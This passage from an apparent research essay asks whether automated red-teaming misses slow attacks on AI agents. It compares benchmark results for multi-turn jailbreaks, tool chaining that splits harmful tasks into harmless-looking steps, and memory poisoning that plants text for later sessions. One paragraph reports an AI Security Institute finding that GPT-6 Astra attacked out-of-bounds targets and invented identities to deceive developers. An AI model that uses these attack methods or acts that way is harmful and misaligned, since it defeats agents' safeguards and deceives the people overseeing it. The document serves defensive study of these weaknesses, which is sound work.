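*There are Levels to It* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) applies this idea to jailbreaks. A high-level policy chooses an approach for each turn, such as a persona to adopt, and a low-level policy writes the message. The high-level policy gets a higher reward when the target's reply is harmful and the attacker's message looks harmless. It also learns to estimate the value of later turns. The low-level policy gets credit for each word according to how much the score changes without it.

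The full system succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B within five turns in 75.2% of cases, compared with 31.2% for the low-level policy alone. The two-level system reached 47.0% when only the low-level policy was trained and 40.7% when only the high-level policy was trained. Separating strategy from wording therefore helped, and training both levels helped more.

Belaire and colleagues also allowed conversations of up to 30 turns, far more than most automated attackers get. With this limit, the version whose high-level policy writes its own guidance succeeded in 95% of cases against the same model and 55% against GPT-4o. Its successful attacks across the tests took only 4.1 turns on average, so it seldom needed a slow approach. Its reward may also have contributed to the short attacks, because it could earn points on every turn.

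The method depends on a reliable score for the harm in each reply. Belaire and colleagues say such a score may not exist for other kinds of task, and that hierarchical training for agentic tasks has received too little attention. An agent that accepts honest help produces no harmful reply, so the high-level policy would have to learn the value of that help only from what happened later.

### What a language model already knows

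Language models do not start from random play, which is the strongest reason to doubt the premise. A model that chose the right action half the time would open the 20-step lock about once in a million tries, while one that chose it 90% of the time would open it about once in eight. In tests across 82 environments, Laidlaw and colleagues likewise found that their measure predicted how much PPO gained from starting with a pre-trained policy.

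Results from simulated networks are mixed. Shaikh and colleagues cite an evaluation by Rigaki and colleagues that compared language models with attackers trained for thousands of episodes. In most scenarios, the language models matched or beat the trained attackers despite having no training in the simulator. In the tests Shaikh and colleagues ran themselves, though, language models alone could not sustain a multi-stage campaign against active defenders. The researchers therefore had a language model set the strategy while a second system, trained by reinforcement learning, chose each action. The language models they tested had 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and were much weaker than GPT-5.5, from which GPT-Red started, so their failures are weak evidence about GPT-Red.

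DialTree more directly supports the view that language models can find preparatory strategies. Its attacker first learned from 397 example conversations. Reinforcement learning then produced strategies that were not in the examples, including false pretexts that build trust and requests that escalate gradually. People have long used both tactics, so the model's earlier training data probably described them, but the model still had to learn that they worked against its target.

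An attacker model won't necessarily use every strategy it has learned about. Even GPT-Red's early attacks in training were crude, according to Wallace and colleagues. More elaborate ones, such as text that imitates the defender's private reasoning, appeared only later. Likewise, a model that has learned about long confidence tricks may not try one while simpler attacks succeed.

A developer can partly avoid this problem by asking for a slow campaign. Wallace and colleagues report that examples or general guidance can easily steer GPT-Red's choice of strategy. The attacker then doesn't have to discover the strategy, though it still has to learn how to make it work.

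GPT-Red also gets much richer feedback than the silent lock gives. Its trial queries can return the result, the defender's full response and judges' assessments. In one exercise, the defender had to protect a four-digit PIN, and GPT-Red learned to narrow the possibilities with repeated queries. Guessing whole PINs could take 10,000 tries, but halving the possibilities each time takes at most 14. A patient attacker would need similar feedback about trust or access, which a real target may not give.

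### What happens when fast exploits stop working

Self-play could push an attacker towards slow campaigns by making fast ones fail. Wallace and colleagues saw the first part of this process in controlled experiments. The attacker found a strategy, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker's success rate dropped until it found another. The attacks started simple and became more complex. In the trust-building example, a defender that blocked the fast exploit would remove the reward that had led the attacker to favour it over the slow campaign.

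A comparison on ten data-theft tasks also suggests that GPT-Red keeps searching after it has found the easy attacks. Both GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 could choose which task to attack next and use lessons from earlier attempts. GPT-5.5 kept pace on the easier tasks but then stalled, while GPT-Red continued to find new attacks.

However, training against a defender that is also learning does not guarantee varied attacks. The early attackers that settled on a narrow class of attacks against a single defender were trained this way, through self-play. Attackers that trained against a fixed defender were even more likely to narrow their strategies, and they did worse against unfamiliar defenders.

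Training against many defenders reduced the problem. In one experiment, OpenAI trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed models and tried each successful attack on the other eight. Many attacks did not transfer, so the attacker had learned weaknesses specific to each model. Similarly, an attacker might learn patience if it trained against a defender that resists every fast attack but trusts a familiar contributor.

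Training can discover a slow campaign only if the environment lets the defender become familiar with someone. GPT-Red's usual exercises don't, because each contains a single attack and nothing carries over to the next. More defenders and training can make that attack more varied or elaborate, but no learner can find a campaign that its environment cannot represent. If OpenAI closed every fast exploit in these exercises, GPT-Red's success rate would fall to zero, and it would have no slow attack to try instead.

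## Whether slow attacks on agents succeed where fast ones fail

In several experiments, attacks spread over many turns or sessions worked on agents that had mostly ignored a single planted message. A red team that tries only fast attacks may therefore miss weaknesses that a slower attacker could exploit. But most of these experiments also gave the slow attacker other advantages, so it is hard to tell how much of its success came from taking longer.

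### One planted message against several

The broadest test is AgentLAB, Jiang and colleagues' benchmark of 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments, including an office workspace and an online shop. One language model plans each attack, a second carries it out and adapts to the agent's behaviour, and a third judges whether it worked. The attacker is the agent's own user in the first two types of attack below, and controls something the agent reads in the other three.

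| Attack type | Method | Attacker turns allowed | Success against GPT-5.1 | Success against Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent hijacking | The user talks the agent into a harmful task over several messages | 7 | 59.8% | 27.2% |
| Tool chaining | The user splits a harmful task into actions that each look harmless | 20 | 94.6% | 73.3% |
| Objective drifting | Text on web pages gradually shifts the agent's priorities | 15 | 73.7% | 5.3% |
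| Task injection | A series of planted texts leads the agent from its user's task to the attacker's | 5 | 21.5% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | Planted text enters the agent's long-term memory and affects a later session | 12 | 51.3% | 38.8% |

Jiang and colleagues give GPT-5.1's average over the five types as 69.9%, but the rates in the table average 60.2%.

High success rates for slow attacks show that slowness helped only if fast attacks with the same goals succeed less often. AgentLAB makes that comparison only for task injection. The fast version is a single planted message telling the agent to put the attacker's task first. The slow version leads the agent from the user's task to the attacker's through intermediate steps. For example, if the user wants a calendar event and the attacker wants an email sent, the first planted text gives the agent a reason to search the inbox, and the text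 it finds there gives it a reason to send the email.

| Agent's model | Single message | Series of up to five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

A model's resistance to the single message poorly predicted its resistance to the series. The single message almost always failed against both GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but about a fifth of the longer attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1 and none did against Claude. The gain against Gemini 3 Flash could easily be due to chance. All the rates in the table are consistent with a set of 144 cases, which would make that gain only three cases.

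Jiang and colleagues also varied the number of turns and the number of times the attacker could revise its text, using GPT-4o and Qwen-3 as targets. Extra turns raised the success rate steeply, while extra revisions raised it more gradually. The success rate for task injection against GPT-4o rose from 0% with no turns to about 80% with five. Against Qwen-3, it levelled off at about 90% by the third turn.

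They conclude that turns matter more than revisions, but the comparison overstates the effect of turns. An attacker with no turns plants nothing, so its success rate must start at zero, and an attack planned in three steps can't finish in two. A single message already worked on GPT-4o in 62.5% of cases, so most of the rise from zero to 80% doesn't come from going slowly.

### What else the slow attacker had

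The single-message attack in AgentLAB used a fixed template. The attacker that wrote the series of texts could run the same case up to five times, read the agent's tool calls and reasoning after each run, and revise the texts. It also drew examples from a library of attacks that had worked on other cases.

Retries alone could explain much of the difference. If the template had also had five tries at GPT-5.1, each with an independent 2.1% chance of success, it would have succeeded in about 10% of cases, roughly half the slow attack's rate. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 99%, well above the slow attack's 79.9%. Real retries help less, because a model tends to resist in the same cases each time, but the experiment didn't measure how much less.

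A fair comparison would give both attackers the same goals, the same underlying model, the same view of the defender and the same number of queries. If the slow attacker can plant five texts in each of five runs, the fast one should be able to test 25 single messages. The experimenter still has to decide whether to match messages or runs, because those 25 messages take 25 runs of the agent and the slow attacker needs only five. The fast attacker should also be a strong one, such as GPT-Red, because almost any slow attack will look good compared with a weak template.

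Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Remember, Retry*, matched budgets in this way for attacks on chatbots, allowing every method at most 20 messages per run, including any it later withdrew. All the methods took several turns, so the experiment doesn't compare slow attacks with fast ones, but it shows how much skill matters at a fixed length. On a standard set of harmful requests, their best attacker succeeded against GPT-4o within five runs in 42.2% of cases, compared with 15.6% for the best rival. That difference is larger than the gain from extra turns in AgentLAB for every model except Llama-3.1.

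The attacker that Novikova and colleagues built can delete a failed message from the conversation and still remember why it failed. AgentLAB's reruns have a similar effect, since the agent starts each one with no memory of the last. A patient attacker would not have this advantage against an agent with long-term memory, because a clumsy first attempt might stay in that memory and make every later attempt harder.

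### When the user is the attacker

*Helpful to a Fault* compares slow and direct attacks by a malicious user. Its attacking system, STING, creates a harmless-looking persona, divides a harmful task into phases and works through them in a conversation of up to ten turns. If that fails, it starts again with a new strategy, up to ten times. The tests use 44 harmful tasks, each in four wordings, and score how much of the task the agent completes from 0 to 100.

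| Agent's model | Direct request | STING, up to 5 strategies | STING, up to 10 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 |

The gain is clear for the first three models, but for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, the margins of error around the direct and ten-strategy scores overlap. The comparison also has the same weakness as AgentLAB's, because STING's score is the best result from up to 100 messages, while the direct request got only one try. Halving the number of strategies lowered the scores only slightly, which suggests that retries don't explain the whole gain, though the attacker still had five chances instead of one.

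Taking more turns is not enough to make an attack succeed. The researchers also tested X-Teaming, a multi-turn attacker designed for chatbots, with up to five strategies per case. It scored below the direct request on every model, and only 2.2 against Claude Sonnet 4.5. A red team that lengthened its episodes without improving its attacker might wrongly conclude that slow attacks don't work.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored planted texts in AgentLAB whether they came singly or in series, but STING doubled its score, and tool chaining worked on it in 73.3% of cases. Jiang and colleagues think that the model's safeguards detect a harmful task when it is requested all at once but not when a user requests it one innocent-looking action at a time. Their test cases support this. They kept only tasks that GPT-5.1 consistently refused when asked directly, yet tool chaining got it to carry out almost all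 of those chosen for that attack. The slow approach clearly beat a plain request there, but it might not have beaten a single, cleverly written message, which nobody tested.

Filters that check one message at a time work poorly against slow attacks. One filter lowered STING's score against Qwen3-Next by only 3.8% in English, while adding a safety rule to the agent's standing instructions lowered it by 38.9%. The rule applies to the whole conversation, so it doesn't depend on any single message looking suspicious.

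### Following an agent through a long task

Agents now carry out tasks with dozens of steps, which gives an attacker more points at which to attack. *AgentDoG2* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, introduces ManipulationArena, a set of 888 attack plans for 30 such tasks. The agent averages about 23 tool calls per run. The attacker first looks for steps that later decisions depend on. In a scheduling task, for instance, everything after the check of people's availability relies on its result. The attacker then watches the agent work and adapts its plan to what the agent does.

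This attacker has more control over its timing than GPT-Red. Its average success rate across seven kinds of attack was nearly twice that of the matching attacks in AgentLAB and another benchmark, AutoControl Arena. But AgentLAB's attacks already take many turns, so the result is mostly about the value of adapting during a task. The researchers also kept only plans from validated runs, which presumably favours plans that work.

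Attack success is harder to measure in long tasks, because an agent can drift from its goal with no attacker involved. ManipulationArena counts an attack as successful only if there is evidence that it caused the violation. Without that requirement, a benchmark could count an agent's ordinary errors as successful slow attacks.

Slow attacks may also be harder to recognise afterwards. *AgentDoG2* reports how well recent models judge whether a completed run was safe. GPT-6.1-Sol was right 94.9% of the time on a benchmark that averages fewer than two tool calls per run, and 62.7% of the time on one that averages 49. Length can't be the only reason for the difference, though, because Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 76.3% on the 49-call benchmark and only 59.2% on one that averages three calls.

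AgentLAB and STING attacked models that have since been replaced, most of them from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI reports progress against long jailbreaks with GPT-6 Astra, so the rates above may overstate how easily attacks on current agents succeed. Some experiments on agents' memory use more recent models and longer delays.

### How planted content reaches a later session

For memory poisoning to work, planted content has to get through four stages:

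1. **Writing.** The agent reads the content during ordinary work, and its memory system saves some version of it.
2. **Storage.** The saved version survives while the system merges, rewrites and adds to its records.
3. **Retrieval.** A later task leads the system to bring the content back.
4. **Action.** The agent does what the content suggests.

In these experiments, the attacker usually acts only once, before the first stage. The attacker needs no patience, as with the planted email that sits in an inbox, but the experiments can still reveal failures that a single-session test would miss.

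In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how often planted content entered an agent's memory and, separately, how often it influenced a later session. Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 cases covering six kinds of attack. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. On average, planted content reached OpenClaw's memory in 34.3% of cases and Hermes's in 66.7%. Once there, it influenced a follow-up session 17.4% of the time on OpenClaw and 64.7% on Hermes.

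The overall success rate is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes when the two rates are multiplied for each kind of attack and the results averaged. Both agents used the same model, so the difference comes from their design. Hermes saves information more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when it decides to search it. A red team that tested the model without the agents' memory systems would have missed this difference.

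Prompt-injection filters catch only some of these attacks. The best filter that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of attacks that contained commands or other telltale patterns, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records of past work. Similarly, in AgentLAB, a detector cut the success rate of multi-turn task injection against Qwen-3 from 93.1% to 6.9%, but cut that of memory poisoning only from 48.0% to 41.2%.

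MPBench has only one follow-up session per case, always on a topic related to the planted content, so it can't show what happens after ten or fifty sessions of unrelated work.

### Immediate and delayed success

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed planted text for much longer. Its benchmark contains 155 sequences of 3 to 60 tasks, and the agent begins each task in a new session with no conversation history. The attacker adds text to a single tool response, usually in the first session, and after that can influence the agent only through the agent's memory. The researchers tested five memory systems that store different kinds of information, such as notes on whole sessions, extracted facts or a network of relations between people and things.

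A language model also improved the planted text for each memory system. It did this in a separate environment, using feedback on how often the agent followed each draft in later sessions. The table shows the improved text's results against GPT-5.6-Luna in sequences of similar tasks.

| Memory system | Runs in which the agent obeyed at once | Later sessions in which it obeyed | Runs with at least one later success |
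|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 4.3% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 25.8% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 9.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 24.7% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

This is one of the fairer comparisons of fast and slow effects, because the text, the model and the agent are the same. The last column is bound to be high, since each run has between seven and eight later sessions on average, and each is another chance for the attack to succeed. But with all five memory systems, the agent was also more likely to obey the text in a typical later session than in the session where it first appeared. This may be because the agent first reads the text in a tool response, from an outside source, and later reads it as part of its own memory.

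The attack text did not always work better after a delay. The language model had improved it specifically for later sessions, and text written to work at once might have done better at the start. Before the improvement, immediate success was higher than later success with every memory system. It was also higher with every system when the agent ran on GPT-5.4-mini without extended reasoning. That model obeyed the improved text at once in about half to three quarters of runs, so a fast attack would have exposed its weakness anyway. The delayed attack reveals more about Luna, which usually resisted at first.

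The tests are too different to compare the last column with the 2.94% success rate that OpenAI reported for indirect attacks on Luna. Some of the attacker's goals in MemoryDojo are mild, such as getting the agent to recommend a particular hotel, and Luna obeyed the text immediately in up to a quarter of runs. Someone would have to run GPT-Red's attacks and the delayed ones on the same tasks to find out how much the delay adds to the success rate.

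### Whether planted content fades

In longer sequences that mixed several kinds of work, the agent obeyed the planted text less often in sessions more than 30 tasks after planting than in the first ten with four of the five memory systems. With Letta, the rate stayed at about 15% throughout. Letta keeps a small block of core memory that the agent sees in every session, so text stored there doesn't need to be retrieved.

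Planted text did worse when Yang and colleagues repeated the mixed sequences after loading each memory with about 48 ordinary conversations.

| Memory system | Later sessions affected, empty memory at start | Later sessions affected, 48 earlier conversations | Runs affected, empty memory at start | Runs affected, 48 earlier conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 8.2% | 4.7% | 46.8% | 31.5% |
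| Graphiti | 2.7% | 1.5% | 25.0% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 14.3% | 0% | 37.9% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 6.4% | 2.6% | 32.3% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 8.4% | 5.3% | 60.5% | 45.2% |

Letta went from the most affected system, measured by sessions, to the only one with no later successes. Its core memory kept text that arrived first and apparently had no room for text that arrived after 48 conversations. In the shorter sequences of similar tasks, planting the text halfway through also reduced Letta's rate, from 46.3% of later sessions to 6.7%, while Mem0's rose slightly.

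An attacker who reaches a new agent early may therefore gain a foothold that a later attacker can't get. This gives attackers a reason to plant content long before they need it, as Volt Typhoon's operators did with their access. It also means a test can overstate the risk if the agent's memory is emptier than it would be in real use, and understate the risk if the memory is fuller.

### Summaries and copies

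Many memory systems save a summary instead of the original text, and the evidence is mixed on whether this removes planted content. Mem0 extracts facts from each session, and the unimproved text got into its memory in 60.8% of runs, compared with about 98% or more for the other four. Graphiti stores whole sessions but returns only short statements about how things are related. In one run the researchers inspected, the planted text was in storage word for word, but the statements the agent received did not include it.

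Attackers can also exploit agents that summarise a conversation when it grows too long and save the result. Dash and colleagues tested attacks that repeat a false claim across several inputs so that the agent treats it as important when summarising. The claim reached memory in 45.1% of cases on OpenClaw and 85.2% on Hermes, the highest rate of any attack on Hermes. In *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque (2026) planted false memories through altered images alone, with success rates of about 60% across five memory designs, including ones that summarise.

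Planted content can also multiply. If an agent retrieves a planted instruction and follows it, the memory system may save a record of what the agent did, which becomes a second copy of the instruction. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five systems. Of the sessions in which Luna retrieved planted content, 18% to 40% included such a copy with the unimproved text, and 37% to 63% did with the improved text. Deleting the original entry would not remove these copies. They may also make the instruction look like established practice, because they are records of the agent following it.

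The agent's normal work thus does some of the upkeep that Volt Typhoon's operators had to do themselves.

### Success rates can hide the benefit of waiting

All the results so far measure how often attacks succeed, but a patient attacker may care more about how much each success gains them.

*From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (Zou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measures the harm that false memories do. Its method, MemHarm, makes small changes to facts in an agent's memory, such as which refunds need a supervisor's approval. It then compares the agent's later performance with that of an identical agent with a clean memory. The score is how much the false memories increase the average share of a task's requirements that the agent fails to meet.

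Choosing changes by how often they succeed was a poor way to find harmful ones. Compared with choosing at random from the same set of possible changes, it raised the success rate by 17.8 percentage points but increased harm by only 0.013, while choosing by harm increased harm by 0.100. On a set of airline and retail tasks with GPT-4o, MemHarm succeeded in 68.8% of cases and an older attack in 70.0%, but MemHarm did about a third more damage. The older attack applies to fewer types of memory, and on matching types MemHarm's lead in damage was small enough to be chance. MemHarm's larger lead over other general-purpose attacks remained when the memory types were identical.

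Zou and colleagues did not vary the delay between planting and use, so their results don't show that harm grows with time. They also let the attacker rehearse in up to 800 pairs of trial runs per case. But their findings suggest that a red team which reports only success rates could run a slow attack, find that it succeeds no more often than a fast one, and miss that it did more damage.

### From sixty sessions to several years

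Researchers use "long-horizon" for attacks that last 5 to 20 attacker turns, about 23 tool calls, or at most 60 working sessions. The espionage campaigns described earlier lasted for months or years. How long 60 sessions take depends on how heavily the agent is used. They take two months for an agent used once a day, but less than a day for one that handles a hundred tasks daily. For a lightly used personal assistant, MemoryDojo already covers a realistic delay in sessions, though not everything else that would change over two months.

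The mechanisms probably carry over to longer periods. An agent that can't recognise a harmful task split across 20 turns is unlikely to recognise it when the pieces arrive a week apart, and content that an agent sees in every session has no obvious reason to stop working. It may even keep working after the model is replaced. The text that the researchers had improved against Luna also worked on three other models, which obeyed it in 32% to 49% of later sessions with Memora. But each run used the same model throughout, so the experiment didn't test replacing the model partway through.

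These per-session rates are hard to extrapolate to longer runs. With Memora and a full memory, the agent obeyed planted text in 5.3% of later sessions. If sessions were independent, about 59% of runs would include at least one success, given the lengths of the sequences. The actual figure was 45%, so successes were concentrated in fewer runs than independence would predict. Projecting the 5.3% over a thousand sessions would predict near-certain success, even though many runs of that length might never produce one.

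The longer planted text has to wait, the more likely someone is to find and delete it. MemoryDojo does not include this risk. If the chance were 1% per session, the text would have a 55% chance of lasting 60 sessions and about a 0.2% chance of lasting 600.

The effect of a long effort to earn trust is even less certain. In *The Long Con on the Web*, the attack succeeded in most cases after five helpful exchanges, so fifty could not do much better. Task injection against Qwen-3 stopped improving after three turns. Against agents this easy to fool, an attacker would gain almost nothing by spending more than a few minutes. A campaign of several months would matter most against an agent like Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resisted all five turns of planted text. Five turns are too few to show whether it would resist five hundred.

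## Whether privileged access makes up for missing patience

A developer could accept that its automated attackers never wait and still trust their results, because those attackers have access that outsiders lack. Patient human attackers spend much of their time finding out how a target works. An internal red team can skip most of that, so it may achieve in a few hours what would take an outsider months. If so, premise 5 is false, and quick tests might even exaggerate the danger.

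### What GPT-Red can do that an outsider can't

GPT-Red can test its drafts on the same model it is about to attack. According to Wallace and colleagues, it can make only a limited number of these queries, but it can learn more from each one than whether the draft worked. Sometimes it gets the full record of what the defender did after reading the draft. Often it also gets token likelihoods, the probabilities that the defender assigned to each small piece of text.

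Likelihoods can show that a failed attack came closer to succeeding. If a new draft raises the probability of the harmful action from one in a million to one in a hundred, the defender will still nearly always refuse. An attacker with access to the likelihoods can detect the increase, while an outsider would see the same refusal both times.

GPT-Red loses only computing time on failed drafts, because OpenAI discards them before the attack that counts. GPT-Red can also write programs that send many queries at once. In one published example, it had the defender's exact instructions and used a single script to test five versions of an attack, five times each. Four versions worked every time and the fifth worked once. GPT-Red then submitted one of the four. An outsider would have had to send 25 messages to a live system to learn the same thing.

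OpenAI's automated attacker for the Atlas browser can read the defender's private reasoning, which the company calls an "asymmetric advantage" over outside attackers. OpenAI hopes to stay ahead of them by using this access, its knowledge of its own defences and its computing power.

### How much the access is worth

Wallace and colleagues measured the value of queries separately from that of GPT-Red's training. They had an ordinary language model try to get a defender to break its developer's instructions. In one version the model made independent attempts, and in the other it saw each result before writing the next. Success rose with the number of queries in both versions. For the same number of queries, the model that could learn from its failures did better, and its lead was clearest when the number of queries was large.

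The comparison with people also shows how much access matters. It used scenarios from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and humans in 13%. According to Wallace and colleagues, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote one attack without any queries, and considerably better when it could query the defender. GPT-Red did better still because it succeeded more often with the same number of queries and tended to use more of them.

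At least part of GPT-Red's lead over people therefore comes from rehearsal. The scenarios and goals were also fixed in advance, so people earned no credit for thinking of a new kind of attack. Wallace and colleagues warn that humans may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

The vending machine in OpenAI's office is the best evidence that rehearsal works outside the laboratory. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a close simulation in which it could watch the agent's tool calls, but it didn't fully know the model or the software around it. After testing many messages in the simulation, it found one that also worked on the live agent. Besides the cheap item and cancelled order described earlier, it got the agent to order a new product worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50. A dishonest customer without the simulation would have had to experiment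 on the live agent, where somebody might have noticed. We can't tell from one machine how often rehearsed attacks carry over.

### More knowledge but fewer moves

The objection would be decisive if a red team could do everything an outsider can do and more. Its best attack would be at least as good as any outsider's, so its success rate would be an upper limit on theirs. Cryptographers reason this way when they assume the enemy knows everything about a cipher except the key.

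GPT-Red has more information than an outsider but can often take fewer actions, since it usually gets one insertion at a point that OpenAI's training system chooses. Suppose a company's agent automatically pays invoices, but only from suppliers with six months of clean history. In every test episode, the attacker is a new supplier. It could read the agent's reasoning and make a thousand queries without ever getting paid, and the measured success rate would be 0%. A dishonest supplier with no special access might succeed on the first attempt after six months of honest deliveries.

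Whether access can replace patience therefore depends on what the attacker uses the time for.

Simulation replaces reconnaissance well. The SolarWinds attackers spent months inside the company before their first known test. With a copy of its development systems and someone to explain them, they could presumably have learned as much in days. But the copy has to be accurate, and a developer's simulation may omit details of how a particular customer has set up its agent.

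Simulation replaces a patient attacker's trial and error even better, as the query experiments show. An outsider who sends one careful probe a week needs about two years to send a hundred, while an automated attacker can send that many in one session.

GPT-Red fooled the vending machine by posing as an administrator, so it did not need to earn trust. OpenAI has since begun testing new safeguards. If an agent can reliably check who is writing to it, posing as an administrator would no longer work, but a regular customer's good record would still pass the check because it is genuine.

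A test of earned trust needs someone or something in the environment that remembers the attacker. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an environment in which language models play all the people. AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack out-of-bounds targets when asked only to complete a security exercise. In some simulations the model invented identities and used them to deceive developers, much as Jia Tan's supporters appear to have done. Simulated people can be targets of deception, but it is harder to make their trust grow at a realistic rate, because a language model playing a maintainer might hand over control after five polite messages.

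A red team can attack during a rare event without waiting for it, provided the developer has thought to include that event in the tests. If an agent handles a very large payment in one of every thousand tasks on average, a random sample of 500 tasks has a 61% chance of containing none. An attacker who watches the agent for 5,000 tasks will almost certainly see one.

**Holding access through updates.** An update can end an attacker's access. One of GPT-Red's best tricks was text that imitated the defender's reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of the attacks in a test set built around this trick, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. An intruder who depended on the trick would have lost access with the new model. A patient one might have prepared by planting something in the agent's memory or copying an access token. A test can reveal such preparation only if the update happens during the episode.

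Over a year, an agent may gain permissions, plug-ins and memories, and its users may check its work less often. A patient attacker can wait for a weakness that doesn't exist yet, which a red team can't find even with complete access to today's agent. A developer could test a copy with a year's worth of added permissions and memories, but would have to guess how the agent and its use will change.

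### A hardened model that still failed later

The MemoryDojo experiments by Yang and colleagues come closest to testing whether protection against fast, privileged attackers carries over to slower attacks. Their main target was GPT-5.6-Luna, a version of the model that OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. With every memory system, Luna was more likely to obey the improved text in a later session than immediately, so OpenAI's training had not removed the extra weakness that appeared after a delay.

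This is only moderate evidence for premise 5. Some of the goals were much milder than the data theft and destructive actions in GPT-Red's training, so Luna may have been less likely to refuse. The attack also relied on rehearsal in a separate environment, not on delay alone. An attacker with both is probably more dangerous than one with only one of them, so a developer that has privileged access could learn more by adding delay.

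### Free failures favour noisy attacks

A red team that faces no penalty for failed attempts will also misjudge which attacks are best. In this invented example, one attack is more likely to work on each try, but its failures attract much more attention.

| | Noisy attack | Quiet attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a single try succeeds | 5% | 2% |
| Chance that a failed try is discovered | 20% | 1% |
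| Success within 50 tries if discovery costs nothing | 92% | 64% |
| Success within 50 tries if discovery ends the campaign | 21% | 52% |

A red team that faces no consequences for failing would choose the noisy attack and report a success rate of 92%, while a real intruder would choose the quiet one and succeed about half the time. The test would overstate the overall danger and direct the developer's attention to the wrong attack. If the developer then trained its agent on the results, the training data would contain many noisy attacks, which a monitoring system might have stopped anyway, and few quiet ones.

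This bias is separate from impatience, since it would remain even if the red team had unlimited time. The two are connected, though, because one of the main reasons for an attacker to go slowly is that being careful lowers the hazard.

OpenAI does require GPT-Red's attacks to be somewhat inconspicuous. In jailbreak exercises, they must look like plausible user conversations, and attacks hidden in images must look natural enough to avoid obvious detection. These rules apply only to the attack that GPT-Red finally submits, so its earlier drafts can be suspicious without being rejected.

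Outsiders can sometimes practise an attack without the intended victim seeing their failures. If the target is a public AI product, anyone can open an account and practise on their own copy of the agent. With an open-weight model, they can also read the token likelihoods. In these cases the red team's access is less of an advantage than it seems, and its results should be closer to what a determined outsider could achieve. A company's internal agent, with private tools and its own instructions, is much harder to copy, so an outsider would have to do at least some of the learning on the live system.

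### Long attacks with nobody watching

AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that an AI attacker has to break into without human help. The targets are networks instead of AI agents, but the results show how long an operation an AI attacker can now sustain.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results from May 2026 for two ranges. The lengths of those ranges come from *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. The newest range, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards switched off. The times in the table come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

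| Range | Length of the attack | Best results | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview, 6 of 10 attempts; GPT-5.5, 3 of 10 | None |
| Cooling Tower | 7 steps, against an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 | None |
| Zero Energy | Median of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11; GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 | Automated controls, but no security team |

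Models' inability to sustain long attacks is therefore no longer a good explanation for why automated attacks are short. GPT-Red was built from GPT-5.5, which completed the 32-step range in fewer than a third of its attempts. A red-teaming model built on GPT-6.2 Astra should be able to carry out much longer operations, if its developer assigns them.

But none of these ranges had people trying to catch the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the Zero Energy result doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access on a live network. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The earlier tests did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off security alerts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices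 After Mythos Test*. An attacker in that position has no reason to stay dormant for two weeks, as SUNBURST did. AISI plans to add real-time incident response to future ranges, which would give the attacker a reason to be careful.

### Human testers and lessons from real attacks

Human red teams might find the slow attacks that automated ones miss. Some practitioners think people are still better at finding them, but the evidence is mostly opinion. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent from the security firm Dreadnode that selects and runs attacks for a human operator. One operator used it to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours, and about 85% succeeded.

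In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda nevertheless said that skilled humans outperform the agent at "nuanced long-horizon reasoning" and "highly contextual social engineering scenarios". Dheekonda has no obvious reason to play down a product that Dreadnode built, so the opinion deserves some weight. But nobody had formally compared the agent with expert humans, and in the Llama Scout study the agent used Kimi 2.5, a weaker model than the ones that solved Zero Energy. Newer models may have closed much of the gap in long technical operations. AISI's ranges contained no real users to deceive, so they don't test Dheekonda's claim about social engineering.

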